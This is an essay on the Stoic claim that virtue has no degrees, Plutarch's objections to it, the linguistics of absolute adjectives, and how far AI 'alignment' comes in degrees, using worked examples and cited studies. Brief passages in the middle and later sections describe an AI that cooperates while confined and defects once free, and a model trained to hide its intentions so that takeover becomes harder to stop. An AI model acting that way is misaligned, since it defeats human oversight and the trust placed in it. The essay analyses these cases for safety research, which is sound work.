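Seneca tells Lucilius that the two of them will be doing well if they reach even the lowest class of progressors, and that, with so much wickedness around, it is a considerable gain not to be among the worst. This is sensible advice, but it's hard to reconcile with the doctrine that all fools are equally miserable. If they are, it isn't clear what someone gains by rising from the bottom to the lowest class of progressors and staying there.

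### Plutarch's three arguments

Plutarch thought that the idea of a progressor who is still completely a fool made no sense. *Quomodo quis suos in virtute sentiat profectus* (1927 translation), his essay on how people can tell that they are becoming more virtuous, starts by arguing that nobody could be aware of making progress in virtue if it removed no folly until the end. In the same way, a music student wouldn't notice any improvement if the lessons left their ignorance as great as before, and a patient wouldn't feel a treatment working if it gave no relief until complete recovery.

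Plutarch is right that something must change gradually if people are to notice their progress, but it doesn't have to be the amount of vice. A drowning man who is swimming upward can see the water getting brighter even though he can't breathe yet. Likewise, a progressor can notice getting angry less often or caring less about money. Most of the signs Plutarch goes on to recommend are of this sort, such as having fewer fits of discouragement, or not being upset to hear that someone your own age has married into money. A Stoic could accept these as signs of progress toward virtue while denying that they show the person has any virtue yet.

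Plutarch's next argument is that nobody could become wise all at once without noticing. If there is nothing between vice and virtue, someone could be the worst of people in the morning and the best by evening. Plutarch says a person would sooner overlook a change like that of Caeneus, a woman in Greek myth who became a man in answer to a prayer, than a change from cowardice and folly to a godlike life. Yet the Stoics themselves spoke of a sage who doesn't know he is one. Plutarch finds such a person easy to understand if people become virtuous gradually, as they gradually reach a place by walking, but impossible to understand if they do so in a leap.

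The Stoics have a good answer to part of this. Suppose a mathematician has written a long proof with two mistakes. She corrects one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The second correction takes the proof from invalid to valid, which is a sharp change, but it alters only a few symbols, and she doesn't know that no mistakes remain. If virtue is a set of beliefs with no mistakes, a person could also reach it through a small correction, without noticing.

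However, the Stoics also said that the new sage goes from complete misery to complete happiness, and it's very hard to believe that a person could fail to notice that change. Plutarch's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the Stoic view of happiness than to the view that virtue has no degrees. Seneca's letter may avoid the problem, because the people in it who are "ignorant of their knowledge" are not sages yet.

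Plutarch's last argument is again that the Stoics' behavior didn't match their doctrine. In their lectures they put the injustice of Aristides on a level with that of the tyrant Phalaris. They also equated the cowardice of Brasidas, a famously brave Spartan general, with that of Dolon, a spy in the *Iliad* who tells the enemy everything as soon as they catch him. But in practice they avoided people like Phalaris and confidently cited people like Aristides on the most important matters.

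This doesn't prove that Aristides had any virtue in the Stoic sense. The Stoics could answer, as they did about sons-in-law, that Aristides had made more progress, which is worth preferring even though it isn't virtue.

Plutarch himself thinks that every kind of evil comes in degrees, and that vice recedes gradually as reason grows. He also thinks that people can estimate their progress, much as sailors use the time and the strength of the wind to estimate how far they have gone. But he agrees with many Stoics that partial virtue is unstable, because a person who stops advancing in philosophy soon starts to slide back.

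### Progress toward virtue without any virtue

Julia Annas complained that the Stoic view leaves no difference between mediocre people and horrendous ones, but she later defended the Stoics on progress. In a passage that Siscoe quotes, she says that there can be degrees of progress toward virtue even if there are no degrees of virtue. When a locksmith files a key, each stroke makes progress toward the right shape, but the key doesn't open the lock at all until the last one.

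This answers the charge that the Stoics contradicted themselves. Siscoe cites two scholars who suspected a contradiction. F. H. Sandbach thought the idea of an improving person was inconsistent with the rest of the doctrine, and Dirk Baltzly wrote that strictly speaking the Stoics had no room for progress "within morality". Annas can agree with Baltzly about that, because progress toward morality doesn't have to happen within it.

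But a person who gets closer to virtue presumably has more coherent beliefs, so the Stoics are just reserving the word "virtue" for people whose beliefs are perfectly coherent. Plutarch could accept all of this and object only to the vocabulary. They would disagree in substance about the further claim that people close to virtue are no better off than people far from it. As Gerson puts it, one fool can be closer to being a sage than another, although both are equally guilty and miserable.

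Shogry's *Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how a fool can improve, starting from a puzzle about shame. The Stoics thought that passions such as grief and fear involve mistakes. A grieving man believes that something bad has happened and that weeping and shrinking inside are appropriate reactions. The first belief is usually false, because he is grieving over something like lost money, which the Stoics didn't consider bad. So it might seem that people who want to improve should get rid of all their passions.

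The difficult case is Alcibiades, the brilliant and badly behaved Athenian. Socrates once convinced him that, despite his noble birth, he was no better than a laborer. Alcibiades burst into tears and begged Socrates to make him virtuous. His grief rested on two beliefs. One was that his own vice was bad, and every Stoic would have to agree with him. The other was that weeping was an appropriate response, which Shogry grants was false.

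Chrysippus seems to have left room for such cases. In another work, Plutarch reports him as saying that some fears, griefs and deceptions "harm us but do not make us worse". Shogry takes "harm" to cover anything that comes from a vicious disposition, which includes everything a fool does. On this reading, "making worse" means moving a person further from virtue, which only some of a fool's actions do. The Stoics could then say that all of a fool's acts are faults and still distinguish the ones that set the fool back.

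To show how a mistake might help, Shogry imagines a sick man called Billy who needs a certain medicine. Billy wrongly believes that it works only after a dose of a particular serum, so he refuses to take it. A wise doctor gives him a placebo and tells him it is the serum, and Billy then takes the medicine. He has gained a new false belief, but he has also acted appropriately, which he wouldn't have done otherwise. Shogry suggests that the Stoics could rank a fool's options by whether he acts appropriately and whether he gains a true and justified belief. Doing both is best, doing only one is neutral, and doing neither makes him worse.

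Shogry thinks that shame can work like Alcibiades' grief. Someone ashamed of a lie they told, or are tempted to tell, has understood something true about lying, even if they react to it badly. Shogry proposes this "progressor shame" tentatively, because the main evidence is one short remark in Diogenes Laertius. If Shogry is right, the Stoics have another answer to Plutarch's argument about noticing. People can make progress by becoming aware of how bad they are, so someone who starts to notice their own lies may even feel that they are getting worse.

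Shogry also suggests measuring how far a fool is from virtue by counting the changes needed to make all their beliefs consistent and secure. By this measure, the best-behaved fool may not be the closest to virtue. Alcibiades, weeping, might need fewer changes than a calm person who has entirely false values but occasionally does the right thing. Shogry admits that this part is speculative, and no ancient text gives such a count. But "closer to virtue" seems to need some measure like this to mean anything, and the measure comes in degrees.

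### The Stoic case restated for AI

Murray (2017), in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, proposed the sage as a model for AI and argued that people should judge an AI system by its internal states, not by consequences outside its control. The paper is older than today's chatbots. Its example of a system that lacked a sense of decorum is Tay, a Microsoft program that began posting racist messages on Twitter.

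Murray suggested several versions of the sage. The simplest is an optimal algorithm, a procedure that solves a problem as well as possible. An AI agent that can't run this algorithm can try to approximate it, and may be able to calculate how close its performance comes. Another is a person who supplies the correct answers. The most ambitious is based on Paul Christiano's idea of an agent that does whatever it expects its overseer to rate highly, with the agent and the overseer improving together.

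Murray accepted that perfect virtue is unattainable and used the sage as something to aim at. A measure of how close an agent comes to the optimal algorithm is a matter of degree, so this borrows the sage without the doctrine that everyone else is equally a fool. To apply that doctrine to AI, we need four premises, and they do different jobs:

| Premise | What it claims | What follows if it is true | What might still be true |
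|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | "Aligned" is true only of a system at the very top of the scale | Every flawed system is misaligned, strictly speaking | Some flawed systems are much safer than others |
| Equal-harm | Every shortfall from full alignment is as bad as every other | Improvements short of the top do no good | Some systems are closer to the top than others |
| Unity | Good traits come all together or not at all, so one flaw spoils the rest | A system with a known flaw isn't really sound in any area | The system behaves well in most areas for now |
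| Firmness | Good conduct short of full alignment is unstable | A good record is not enough reason to rely on a system | The system behaves well for years |

The endpoint premise has hardly any practical consequences on its own, though it sounds the most extreme. Suppose one system fails on one task in a hundred and another fails on one in ten thousand. The premise implies that both are misaligned, but gives no reason to think they are equally dangerous.

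The claim that a nearly aligned system is no better than a badly misaligned one therefore depends on the equal-harm premise. Someone could refuse to use any flawed system without accepting that premise. They might think that some flawed systems are better than others, but that all of them could go wrong without warning and the stakes are too high to risk it. That argument uses the firmness premise, and Plutarch's view of partial virtue shows that a person can accept that premise and still believe in degrees of virtue. None of the four premises implies that a system can't get closer to full alignment.

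Two of these premises go beyond what the Stoics claimed. When the Stoics said that all faults are equal, they meant equally wrong, not equally damaging. In their example of the captain, losing the gold does far more damage than losing the straw. The equal-harm premise is about damage, so the Stoic argument gives it almost no support. Similarly, the Stoics thought that a liar can't be truly brave or just, but Gerson points out that they didn't mean a liar is likely to commit murder. The interesting version of the unity premise for AI is a prediction of that kind, that a system with one bad trait will have others.

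The firmness premise carries over better to AI. Murray mentions an AI system that cooperates while people keep it confined, and stops once it is free and has the advantage. Until then it acts just like a sincerely cooperative system, as Lysis acted just like a sage until his arrest. In both cases people have a practical reason to care about disposition as well as past behavior.

The biggest difference between virtue and alignment is who benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics called something good only if it makes up or causes the happiness of the person who has it. They thought virtue was enough for happiness, so a sage is perfectly happy even on the rack. The drowning man represents someone whose own life is going badly. But people want AI systems to be aligned mainly because of what the systems will do to everyone else. A nearly aligned system might benefit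 its users a great deal even if it gained nothing itself.

The Stoics' own theory supports this. They thought justice consists in giving other people the right amounts of things like money and safety, which have value although they are not strictly good. The Stoics would say that a progressor who repays nine debts out of ten has no justice, but nine creditors have their money back. If we judge the progressor by the effects on others, as people usually judge an AI system, the number of debts repaid matters.

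The Stoics also had only one thing to live in agreement with, which was nature, or the reason of Zeus that runs through it. An AI system can have several targets, so "the very top of the scale" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one.

Finally, the sage who doesn't know he is a sage makes more sense as an AI system than as a person. Plutarch's best objection was that nobody could miss the change from misery to happiness, but alignment doesn't require that change. Developers could remove a system's last flaw without knowing it was the last, as the mathematician did with the last mistake in her proof. They would then have a fully aligned system but no way to tell it from the previous day's version.

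## Whether "aligned" works like "tall" or like "straight"

According to the endpoint premise, "aligned" applies only to a system at the very top of the scale. This is a claim about what the word means, so we can test it the way linguists do, by checking which sentences sound right.

Linguists call an adjective gradable if it allows comparisons. "Tall" is gradable but "extinct" isn't, since people don't describe one species as more extinct than another. "Aligned" is also gradable, since Anthropic has called a model its most aligned to date. The endpoint premise could still be true, because some gradable adjectives strictly apply only at an end of their scale.

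"Tall" is a relative gradable adjective, which means its threshold moves with the context. A girl of 1.4 meters is tall for a seven-year-old but short for a basketball player. *Scale Structure and the Semantic Typology of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2002) gives the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was expensive, but inexpensive compared to other space missions.

"Straight" is an absolute gradable adjective, and its threshold stays at the top of the scale. A rod is straight only if it has no bend, just as a cup is empty only if it has nothing in it. Other absolute adjectives have their threshold at the bottom, so a rod with any bend is bent and a table with any water on it is wet. Every rod is therefore either straight or bent, whereas many people are neither tall nor short.

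### How to tell the two kinds apart

Suppose one of two low heaps of sand is a bit higher than the other. If someone says "point to the tall one", the listener can easily do it by setting the threshold for "tall" somewhere between the two heights. Now suppose a cup is half full and a mug is three-quarters full. The cup is emptier, but "point to the empty one" is a strange request. Siscoe, who uses both examples, adds that the request makes sense if the cup is completely empty and the mug has a swallow left in it.

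Another test is whether removing one unit can change whether the word applies. One inch never seems to make the difference between being tall and not tall. But if it never does, we can start with a tall man, take off an inch at a time, and conclude that a man of three feet is tall. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. "Empty" avoids it, because pouring out the last ounce of water in a cup makes the cup empty.

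Kennedy and McNally also point out that calling a rod "pretty long" implies that it is long, while calling it "pretty straight" implies that it isn't quite straight. Similarly, a half-full glass isn't full.

One objection is that people call a stadium empty when a few hundred fans have turned up. Siscoe answers that this is loose talk, strictly false but close enough for the purpose. The evidence is that a change of context can bring back the strict meaning. If the boss of a demolition crew asks whether the stadium is empty, the owner can't truthfully say yes while one person is still inside. "Tall" doesn't become strict in this way. Even if a forester is looking for a redwood that beats the 380-foot record, a park whose tallest tree is 375 feet still has tall redwoods.

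*Meaning and Context in Children's Understanding of Gradable Adjectives* (Syrett, Kennedy and Lidz, 2009) makes the same distinction between words whose application really shifts with context and words that people use to convey information even where they don't strictly apply.

Some linguists doubt that loose talk can explain so much. Siu, in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, discusses the sentence "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner". If "clean" meant perfectly clean, this sentence would be a contradiction, yet it sounds fine. Siu challenges the reply that "clean" here loosely conveys "close to perfectly clean".

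Assaf Toledo and Galit Sassoon raise a similar problem. People expect a "clean" surgical instrument to be much cleaner than a "clean" kitchen knife. Siscoe replies that surgery leaves less room for loose talk. That's plausible, but it's hard to distinguish a change in how loosely people may speak from a change in how clean something must be to count as "clean". The demolition boss example is the best evidence that the two differ.

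### Five claims about virtue, and the "virtuous enough" view

Siscoe argues that "virtuous" works like "straight". If so, the Stoics' critics were wrong to think that these five claims can't all be true:

1. Only the perfectly virtuous are truly virtuous.
2. Everyone is either virtuous or vicious.
3. It is appropriate to describe ordinary, imperfect people as virtuous.
4. One imperfect person can be more virtuous than another.
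5. People can make moral progress without becoming perfect.

On this reading, "virtuous" applies only at the top of the scale, and everyone lower down is vicious, just as any rod that isn't straight is bent. People who call an imperfect friend virtuous are speaking loosely, like someone who calls a stadium empty when a few people are still in it. One person can still be more virtuous than another, and a person can become more virtuous, without anyone reaching the top, just as one bent rod can be straighter than another.

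Siscoe supports this by applying the tests to "honest". If John has told three lies today and Mary two, Mary has been more honest, but "point to the honest one" sounds wrong. It sounds fine if John has told one lie and Mary none. But because honesty is a disposition, Siscoe says a dishonest person becomes honest by losing the last disposition to lie, not by telling one lie fewer.

Like "empty", "honest" seems to have a stricter standard in some contexts than in others. A manager who rejects an applicant for lying on a form might say "We need someone who is honest". An intelligence agency might say the same about an applicant who told no lies but failed to mention a former marriage.

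Siscoe presents this as a way to make the five claims consistent, not as a history of Stoic thought. The proposal allows comparisons of justice, whereas the Stoics denied that justice has degrees.

The rival view is that anyone who is virtuous enough is virtuous. The demand for perfection rules out nearly everyone who grows up in an unjust society. Julia Annas, for example, thinks that the Roman Stoics weren't fully virtuous because they tolerated slavery. Christine Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to things "in an excellent or good enough way". She thinks that what counts as good enough depends on the circumstances, because the world is full of scarcity, catastrophe and conflict. Dan Russell also thinks that someone who is virtuous enough is virtuous, even if not perfectly so.

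Siscoe replies in *The Demandingness of Virtue* (2020) that a threshold that shifts with circumstances is a feature of relative adjectives, and that "virtuous" behaves like an absolute adjective. On this view, people who are good enough are virtuous only loosely speaking.

This reply depends on the tests, and other philosophers have got different results with them. In *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017) find nothing wrong with "What she did was ethical, although it could have been more ethical", whereas "The glass is full, but it could be fuller" sounds contradictory. They also accept that donating to a charity is virtuous and volunteering for one is more virtuous. These examples suggest that moral words are like "tall".

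On the other hand, they notice that "perfectly ethical" sounds natural, which suggests a scale with a top, and that "a generous act for a miser" sounds slightly odd. People often say "tall for a five-year-old", but calling something "straight for a TV antenna" means it isn't straight.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz lean toward "relative" overall. They suggest that "perfectly ethical", like "perfectly healthy", means ethical in every respect, so the phrase needn't mean the top of a single scale. They also suggest that the threshold for a moral word depends on the speaker's values, not on the other things being compared. The threshold would then be like the pass mark in an exam, which can be 60 out of 100 however well the other candidates do.

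Siscoe sets aside the option of a fixed pass mark below the top, on the grounds that linguists don't currently treat it as a serious competitor. But Faroldi and Soria Ruiz's proposal looks quite close to it, and it would let Swanton and Russell keep "good enough" without treating "virtuous" exactly like "tall". The question is still open because both sides rely mostly on their own sense of which sentences sound right.

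### The tests on "aligned"

"Aligned" gives mixed results too. The judgments below are informal, and some speakers will disagree with them.

| Test sentence | How it sounds | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is aligned, but it could be more aligned" | Fine | "Tall" |
| "This model is only partly aligned, so it isn't aligned" | Reasonable | "Full" |
| "Use the aligned one", said of two models that lie in 2% and 3% of conversations | Odd | "Empty" |
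| "This model is aligned for a 2022 chatbot" | Like a hint that it isn't really aligned | "Straight" |
| "This model isn't aligned, so it is misaligned" | Doubtful | "Tall", since people who aren't tall needn't be short |

The last sentence is doubtful because many people would hesitate to call a base model either aligned or misaligned. If "aligned" worked exactly like "straight", there would be no middle ground, and any system with the slightest flaw would be misaligned.

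The origin of the word "aligned" supports the endpoint premise. Kennedy and McNally study adjectives that come from verbs, as "aligned" comes from "align". When a verb describes a process that can be completed, the adjective usually has a scale with a bottom and a top. A truck can be half loaded or completely loaded, and teeth can be fully straightened. Aligning a car's wheels is also a process that a mechanic can finish, after which the wheels are aligned.

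But the same comparison shows how "aligned" can mislead. Kennedy and McNally point out that a truck can be completely loaded with the hay and still not be full, because "loaded" measures how far the loading has gone, not how much of the space is taken up. Engineers sometimes call a model "aligned" because it has been through post-training, unlike a base model. In that sense, a model can be completely aligned once its training is over and still fit its target badly.

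Words can also move from one kind to the other. According to Kennedy and McNally, "educated" used to mean having received an education, and now it usually means having a high standard of learning. "Dry" has both uses. A dry countertop has no water on it, but a dry region still gets some rain. "Aligned" may well be like "dry", with a strict use in definitions and a relaxed one in conversation. People who argue about whether a model is aligned may be using the word in different senses.

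### Whether the scale has a top

Nothing can be maximally tall, because for any height there is a greater one. Kennedy and McNally conclude that an adjective whose scale has no ends can't have its threshold at an end. So the endpoint premise can be true only if alignment has a maximum, and whether it does depends on the target.

Alignment has a maximum if the target is a finite list of rules. Suppose there are twenty rules, such as "never reveal a customer's password", each clear enough that any action either breaks it or doesn't. A system that would never break any of them is at the maximum. Carlsmith's full alignment also has a maximum, since the number of inputs that lead to misaligned behavior can't go below zero. In general, if we define alignment as the absence of something bad, perfect alignment is well defined, even if no system ever reaches it.

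"Help people as much as possible" may have no top, because for any good piece of advice there might be a better one. "Human values" may have more than one top. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz think it plausible that moral value orders things only partially, so that in some pairs neither thing is better, yet the two aren't equal. One system might be a little more honest and another a little kinder, with neither better overall. If no other system is better than either, both are at the top of the scale.

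In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which sounds like a yes-or-no condition. But in an appendix they describe alignment as "the degree of overlap between the way two agents rank different outcomes". An agent whose only desire is to see someone else's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with that person.

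Askell and colleagues don't define "overlap" precisely. One simple way to measure it is to count the pairs of outcomes that both agents rank in the same order.

Suppose Mara wants an assistant to book her a holiday. She likes the lake best, then the mountains, then the city, and staying at home least. These four outcomes make six pairs, and the assistant gets a point for each pair it ranks in the same order she does. An assistant that agrees with her on every pair scores 6/6, the top of the scale, and one that ranks everything backwards scores 0/6.

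Suppose the assistant's ranking matches Mara's except that two adjacent options are swapped. It gets one pair wrong and scores 5/6, or about 83%, whichever two they are. But which two are swapped affects what the assistant books. If all four options are available, an assistant that has swapped the lake and the mountains always sends her to the mountains, while one that has swapped the city and home still sends her to the lake.

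The results also depend on how many options are available. The table shows how often each assistant makes the wrong choice if some options are sold out at random:

| Swapped pair | Score | Wrong with two options left | Wrong with three left | Wrong with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and mountains | 5/6 | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 2 | Always |
| Mountains and city | 5/6 | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 4 | Never |
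| City and home | 5/6 | 1 time in 6 | Never | Never |

With two options left, all three assistants do equally well, because the score is the chance of choosing correctly between two randomly picked outcomes. With more options, a mistake near the top of the ranking matters more and a mistake near the bottom matters less.

An assistant with a lower score can even make better choices. One that ranks the lake first but has the other three destinations in reverse order agrees with Mara on only three of the six pairs, yet it books the lake whenever all four are available. The assistant that swaps her top two scores 5/6 but never books the lake in that situation. With ten destinations there are 45 pairs, so an assistant that swaps only the top two scores 44/45, or about 98%, and still makes the wrong choice whenever all ten are available.

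The score also leaves out how strong Mara's preference is. She may like the lake only slightly more than the mountains, in which case the wrong booking hardly matters. Or she may have a heart condition that makes high altitude dangerous. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so the score is too.

An assistant that serves two people may be unable to get the top score with both. Suppose Mara's brother Theo agrees with her except that he prefers the mountains to the lake. Any ranking that scores 6/6 with one of them scores at most 5/6 with the other. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with any two different humans, because any two people have some conflicting desires or values. Someone who applies the endpoint premise to "aligned with everyone" must either accept that no system could qualify or count the best compromise as the maximum.

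### What the word can and can't settle

The endpoint premise is true of "fully aligned" wherever the target gives the scale a top. It is less clear whether the premise is true of plain "aligned", because the tests give mixed results and people readily call a model aligned while expecting the next one to be better aligned. A strict speaker can treat this usage as loose talk, as Siscoe does with "virtuous", and that view is hard to disprove. They can also announce that they will use the word strictly, as the demolition boss does with "empty".

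However people use "aligned", the underlying facts come in degrees. Whether Mara's assistant scores 3/6 or 5/6, someone who uses the word strictly will say it isn't aligned, but will still agree that 5/6 is the higher score.

We also can't learn from the meaning of the word how much a shortfall matters. Suppose one cup has a drop of water left in it and another has a drop of nerve agent. Neither cup is strictly empty, and both are equally close to it, but only one is safe to drink from, and we have to test the drops to find out which.

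## Different ways of being partly aligned

Two systems can fall equally far short of full alignment in quite different ways, as Mara's holiday assistants did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI's alignment is "not a single spectrum with one dimension of variance".

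"Partly aligned" can mean at least four things:

- *Coverage*: the system acts as the target requires in some situations but not in others.
- *Content*: the target contains several values, and the system gives weight to some of them and none at all to the rest.
- *Strength*: the system gives weight to everything in the target, but something else it pursues can outweigh it.
- *Firmness*: the system fits the target now, but would stop fitting it under pressure, after reflection or after further training.

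We can test coverage by making the same request in different settings. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared responses to harmful requests across languages. Claude and GPT models were generally safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek models showed the reverse. Refusals of different kinds of harm, however, were closely correlated. Someone who varied the topic but tested only in English would therefore have found a model consistent and missed the differences between languages.

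The right conduct can also depend on the setting. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, imagine a mental health assistant used in both the United States and China. American users might want advice centered on the individual, while Chinese users might want advice that involves the family. An assistant that gives everyone the first kind of advice could suit the American users well and the Chinese users badly.

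Mara's heart condition shows the difference between content and strength. Suppose two hotels are identical except that one is at an altitude dangerous for her. An assistant that gives her health no weight will pick the dangerous hotel about half the time, while one that gives it even a little weight will always pick the safer hotel, because nothing else differs.

Now suppose the higher hotel pays the assistant's owner a commission, and the assistant treats Mara's safety as worth $40. It will keep her safe if the commission is $39 and send her to the higher hotel if it is $41. So we can test whether the assistant lacks a value by removing the commission, and measure how strong the value is by raising the commission.

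The institute draws the same distinction between giving an AI only some human values and giving it all of them at a low weight. A value with a low weight can still matter once the AI has enough of everything else, while a missing value never will.

We can test firmness by putting the system under pressure, or training it further, and seeing whether it still behaves well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this "alignment persistence" in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, and test it with hostile prompts and with training on harmful examples. These tests are slightly different. A hostile prompt is part of the situation, so a system that gives in to one has a gap in its coverage, whereas further training changes the system itself. The institute also expects, for the most part, that good values wouldn't survive once an AI began to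 examine and modify itself.

The four meanings overlap because coverage describes what a system does, while content and strength help explain why. An assistant that ignores health will serve healthy customers well but endanger Mara. Nobody can tell from one bad booking whether the assistant gave her health no weight or valued it at $40 and traded it for something it valued more.

### Three systems that pass 95 tests out of 100

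Suppose a company tests three chatbots on the same 100 customer questions, and each passes 95.

- The *erratic* system has a 5% chance of failing on any question.
- The *blind-spot* system always fails on questions about medicine doses, which make up five of the 100, and never fails on anything else.
- The *fair-weather* system behaves well as long as a question is short and tidy, as 95 of them are. It fails on the other five, which the testers copied from long, rambling chats with real customers.

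The company then tries all three at a pharmacy and a garden center, each of which gets 1,000 questions a day. At the pharmacy, 600 are about doses and 800 are rambling. At the garden center, none are about doses and 100 are rambling.

| System | Failures in the test | Daily failures at the pharmacy | Daily failures at the garden center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 5 in 100 | About 50 | About 50 |
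| Blind-spot | 5 in 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Fair-weather | 5 in 100 | 800 | 100 |

The blind-spot system is the best choice for the garden center and a terrible one for the pharmacy. The erratic system is equally good in both places, and it's the easiest to improve. If it answers each question three times and the company uses the majority answer, its failure rate drops from 5% to about 0.7%, provided the failures are independent. The other two would give the same bad answer three times. But the erratic system is poor at long jobs. If a job takes 50 steps and every step has to go right, it will succeed only about one time in thirteen.

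Asking the same 100 questions again would identify the erratic system, because it would mostly fail on different ones the second time. To tell the other two apart, the company would need to ask tidy questions about doses and rambling questions about other things, and it would only think to do that if it already suspected the problem. This is a good reason to monitor systems in use as well as test them. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that look for problems.

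Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have a measure that separates consistent errors from random ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance comes from answering differently each time. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If we count each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and use squared error, the erratic system's error-incoherence is 95%. It is zero for the other two, so we can use the measure to identify the erratic system but not to distinguish a blind spot from fair-weather conduct.

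Hägele and colleagues asked several models from 2025 the same questions at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. They predict that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, much of the evidence comes from science questions and coding, where a wrong answer often shows a lack of ability.

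The institute uses the same figure, warning that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily "95 percent nice". The three chatbots show that this is right, since you can't tell from the score what the other 5 percent consists of or how large it will be in other settings. A score can overstate or understate how good a system is, and at the garden center the blind-spot system is better than its score suggests.

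### When two systems can't be ranked

If one system is at least as good as another on every dimension, and better on at least one, then it is better aligned however we weight the dimensions. If each system is better on some dimension, we can't rank them without deciding which dimensions matter more, so the ordering is only partial.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three safety tests. The first measures how well a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of AI agents' actions, the second whether it resists instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads, and the third how little of a harmful task it completes when a user asks for it.

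Amazon's Nova-Lite beats Nova-Pro on all three tests (counting balanced accuracy as the score for recognizing unsafe behavior), so that pair is easy to rank. But the 18 models make 153 pairs, and one model beats the other on all three tests in only 36 of them. That is about 24%, close to the 25% we would expect if the three scores were unrelated.

With more dimensions, clear winners become very rare. If ten scores were unrelated, one system would beat the other on all ten in only one pair out of 512. Real scores are often related, but requiring improvement on every dimension can still be too strict. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with examples that rewarded traits like honesty and caution. The resulting model beat the ordinary version on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with 30 of the improvements statistically significant, but did significantly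 worse on three. Under that requirement, we can't rank the two models, but most people would surely prefer the new one unless those three tests covered something vital.

### Kinds of alignment that conflict

There are further conflicts between targets. In *types and degrees of alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists ten things that people might want from an AI, and argues that no system can do them all at once. The names are Mowshowitz's own:

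| Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Literal (Personal) Genie | Exactly what its user says |
| Minion | What the user meant |
| Personal | What the user would want it to do |
| Forceful | What is best for the user, whatever they say or want |
| Literal Genie | Exactly what people collectively tell it |
| Public Servant | What the public wants |
| Value | What the public's values imply |
| Cincinnatus | What needs doing, whether or not people like it |
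| Robin Williams | What a good-hearted helper would do, like the genie in *Aladdin* |
| Arbiter | What a fixed set of rules requires |

Suppose Mara's brother Theo has had a few drinks and tells his assistant to bet his rent on number seven, the gray horse. Number seven is actually brown, and the gray horse is number four. A Literal Genie bets the rent on seven, a Minion bets it on four, and a Forceful assistant doesn't bet at all, so no assistant can do what all three would do.

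But if Theo asks what time the race starts, all ten kinds of assistant will probably give the same answer. The list shows that no AI can be perfectly aligned in all ten ways, but an AI might still do fairly well by several of them. Mowshowitz writes that a machine can't serve two masters any more than a man can. A commenter on the post replies that people serve several all the time, such as their family, community and country, and that an AI could become better aligned with many parties without being perfectly aligned with any. In ordinary use, the commenter seems right. Mowshowitz's worry applies better when someone can put the machine under any stress they like, because they can look for requests that force it to choose between masters.

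Mowshowitz also describes six types of alignment, including "fragile", which often breaks in unfamiliar conditions, and "robust", which survives them. The six can't all be ranked on a single scale, because a "strict" system follows its instructions to the letter but may not care about anyone, while a "friendly" one cares about people but might be easy to fool.

Definitions of alignment can also conflict, as Jha and colleagues showed with the training that stops a model from making up facts. Besides task reliability, they define *social judiciousness* and *takeover avoidance*. A system lacks the first if it creates or worsens bad trends in society, and the second if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. In another of their examples, developers train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. The model's visible behavior then better matches what the developers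 want, but it may have learned to hide its intentions, which would make a takeover harder to prevent.

A system could be reliable, good for society and not inclined to take control, so Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single ideal could unify these three. They compare them to "red all over" and "green all over", but nothing can be both of those colors all over. Running may be good for the heart and bad for the knees, yet a person can have a healthy heart and healthy knees. The examples do show that developers face hard choices about what to work on. Großmann, who cites the paper, accepts that people can manage conflicting aims together, but points out that somebody has to keep deciding how.

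Jha and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, but some experiments have found similar conflicts:

- *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that making a small Llama model more factual could weaken its safety training.
- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many training set-ups and found that the more safety improved, the more helpfulness tended to fall. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation.
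- *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tried several ways of training a model in Hausa, and none produced one that was safe, helpful and fluent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also shows a conflict. In tests without its usual safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

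These results don't show that the conflicts are unavoidable. The study of helpfulness used one training method and one benchmark, and its training missed better strategies. In the OpenAI experiment, scores on most of the 53 tests improved together. Some apparent conflicts are noise. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that completed less of a harmful task seemed worse at recognizing harmless behavior, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

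### Whether one overall score still means anything

Companies often summarize alignment in a single claim. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note that OpenAI calls its Astra model its "most aligned model", much as Anthropic did with Opus 5. They add that labs often test different things, which makes such claims hard to compare.

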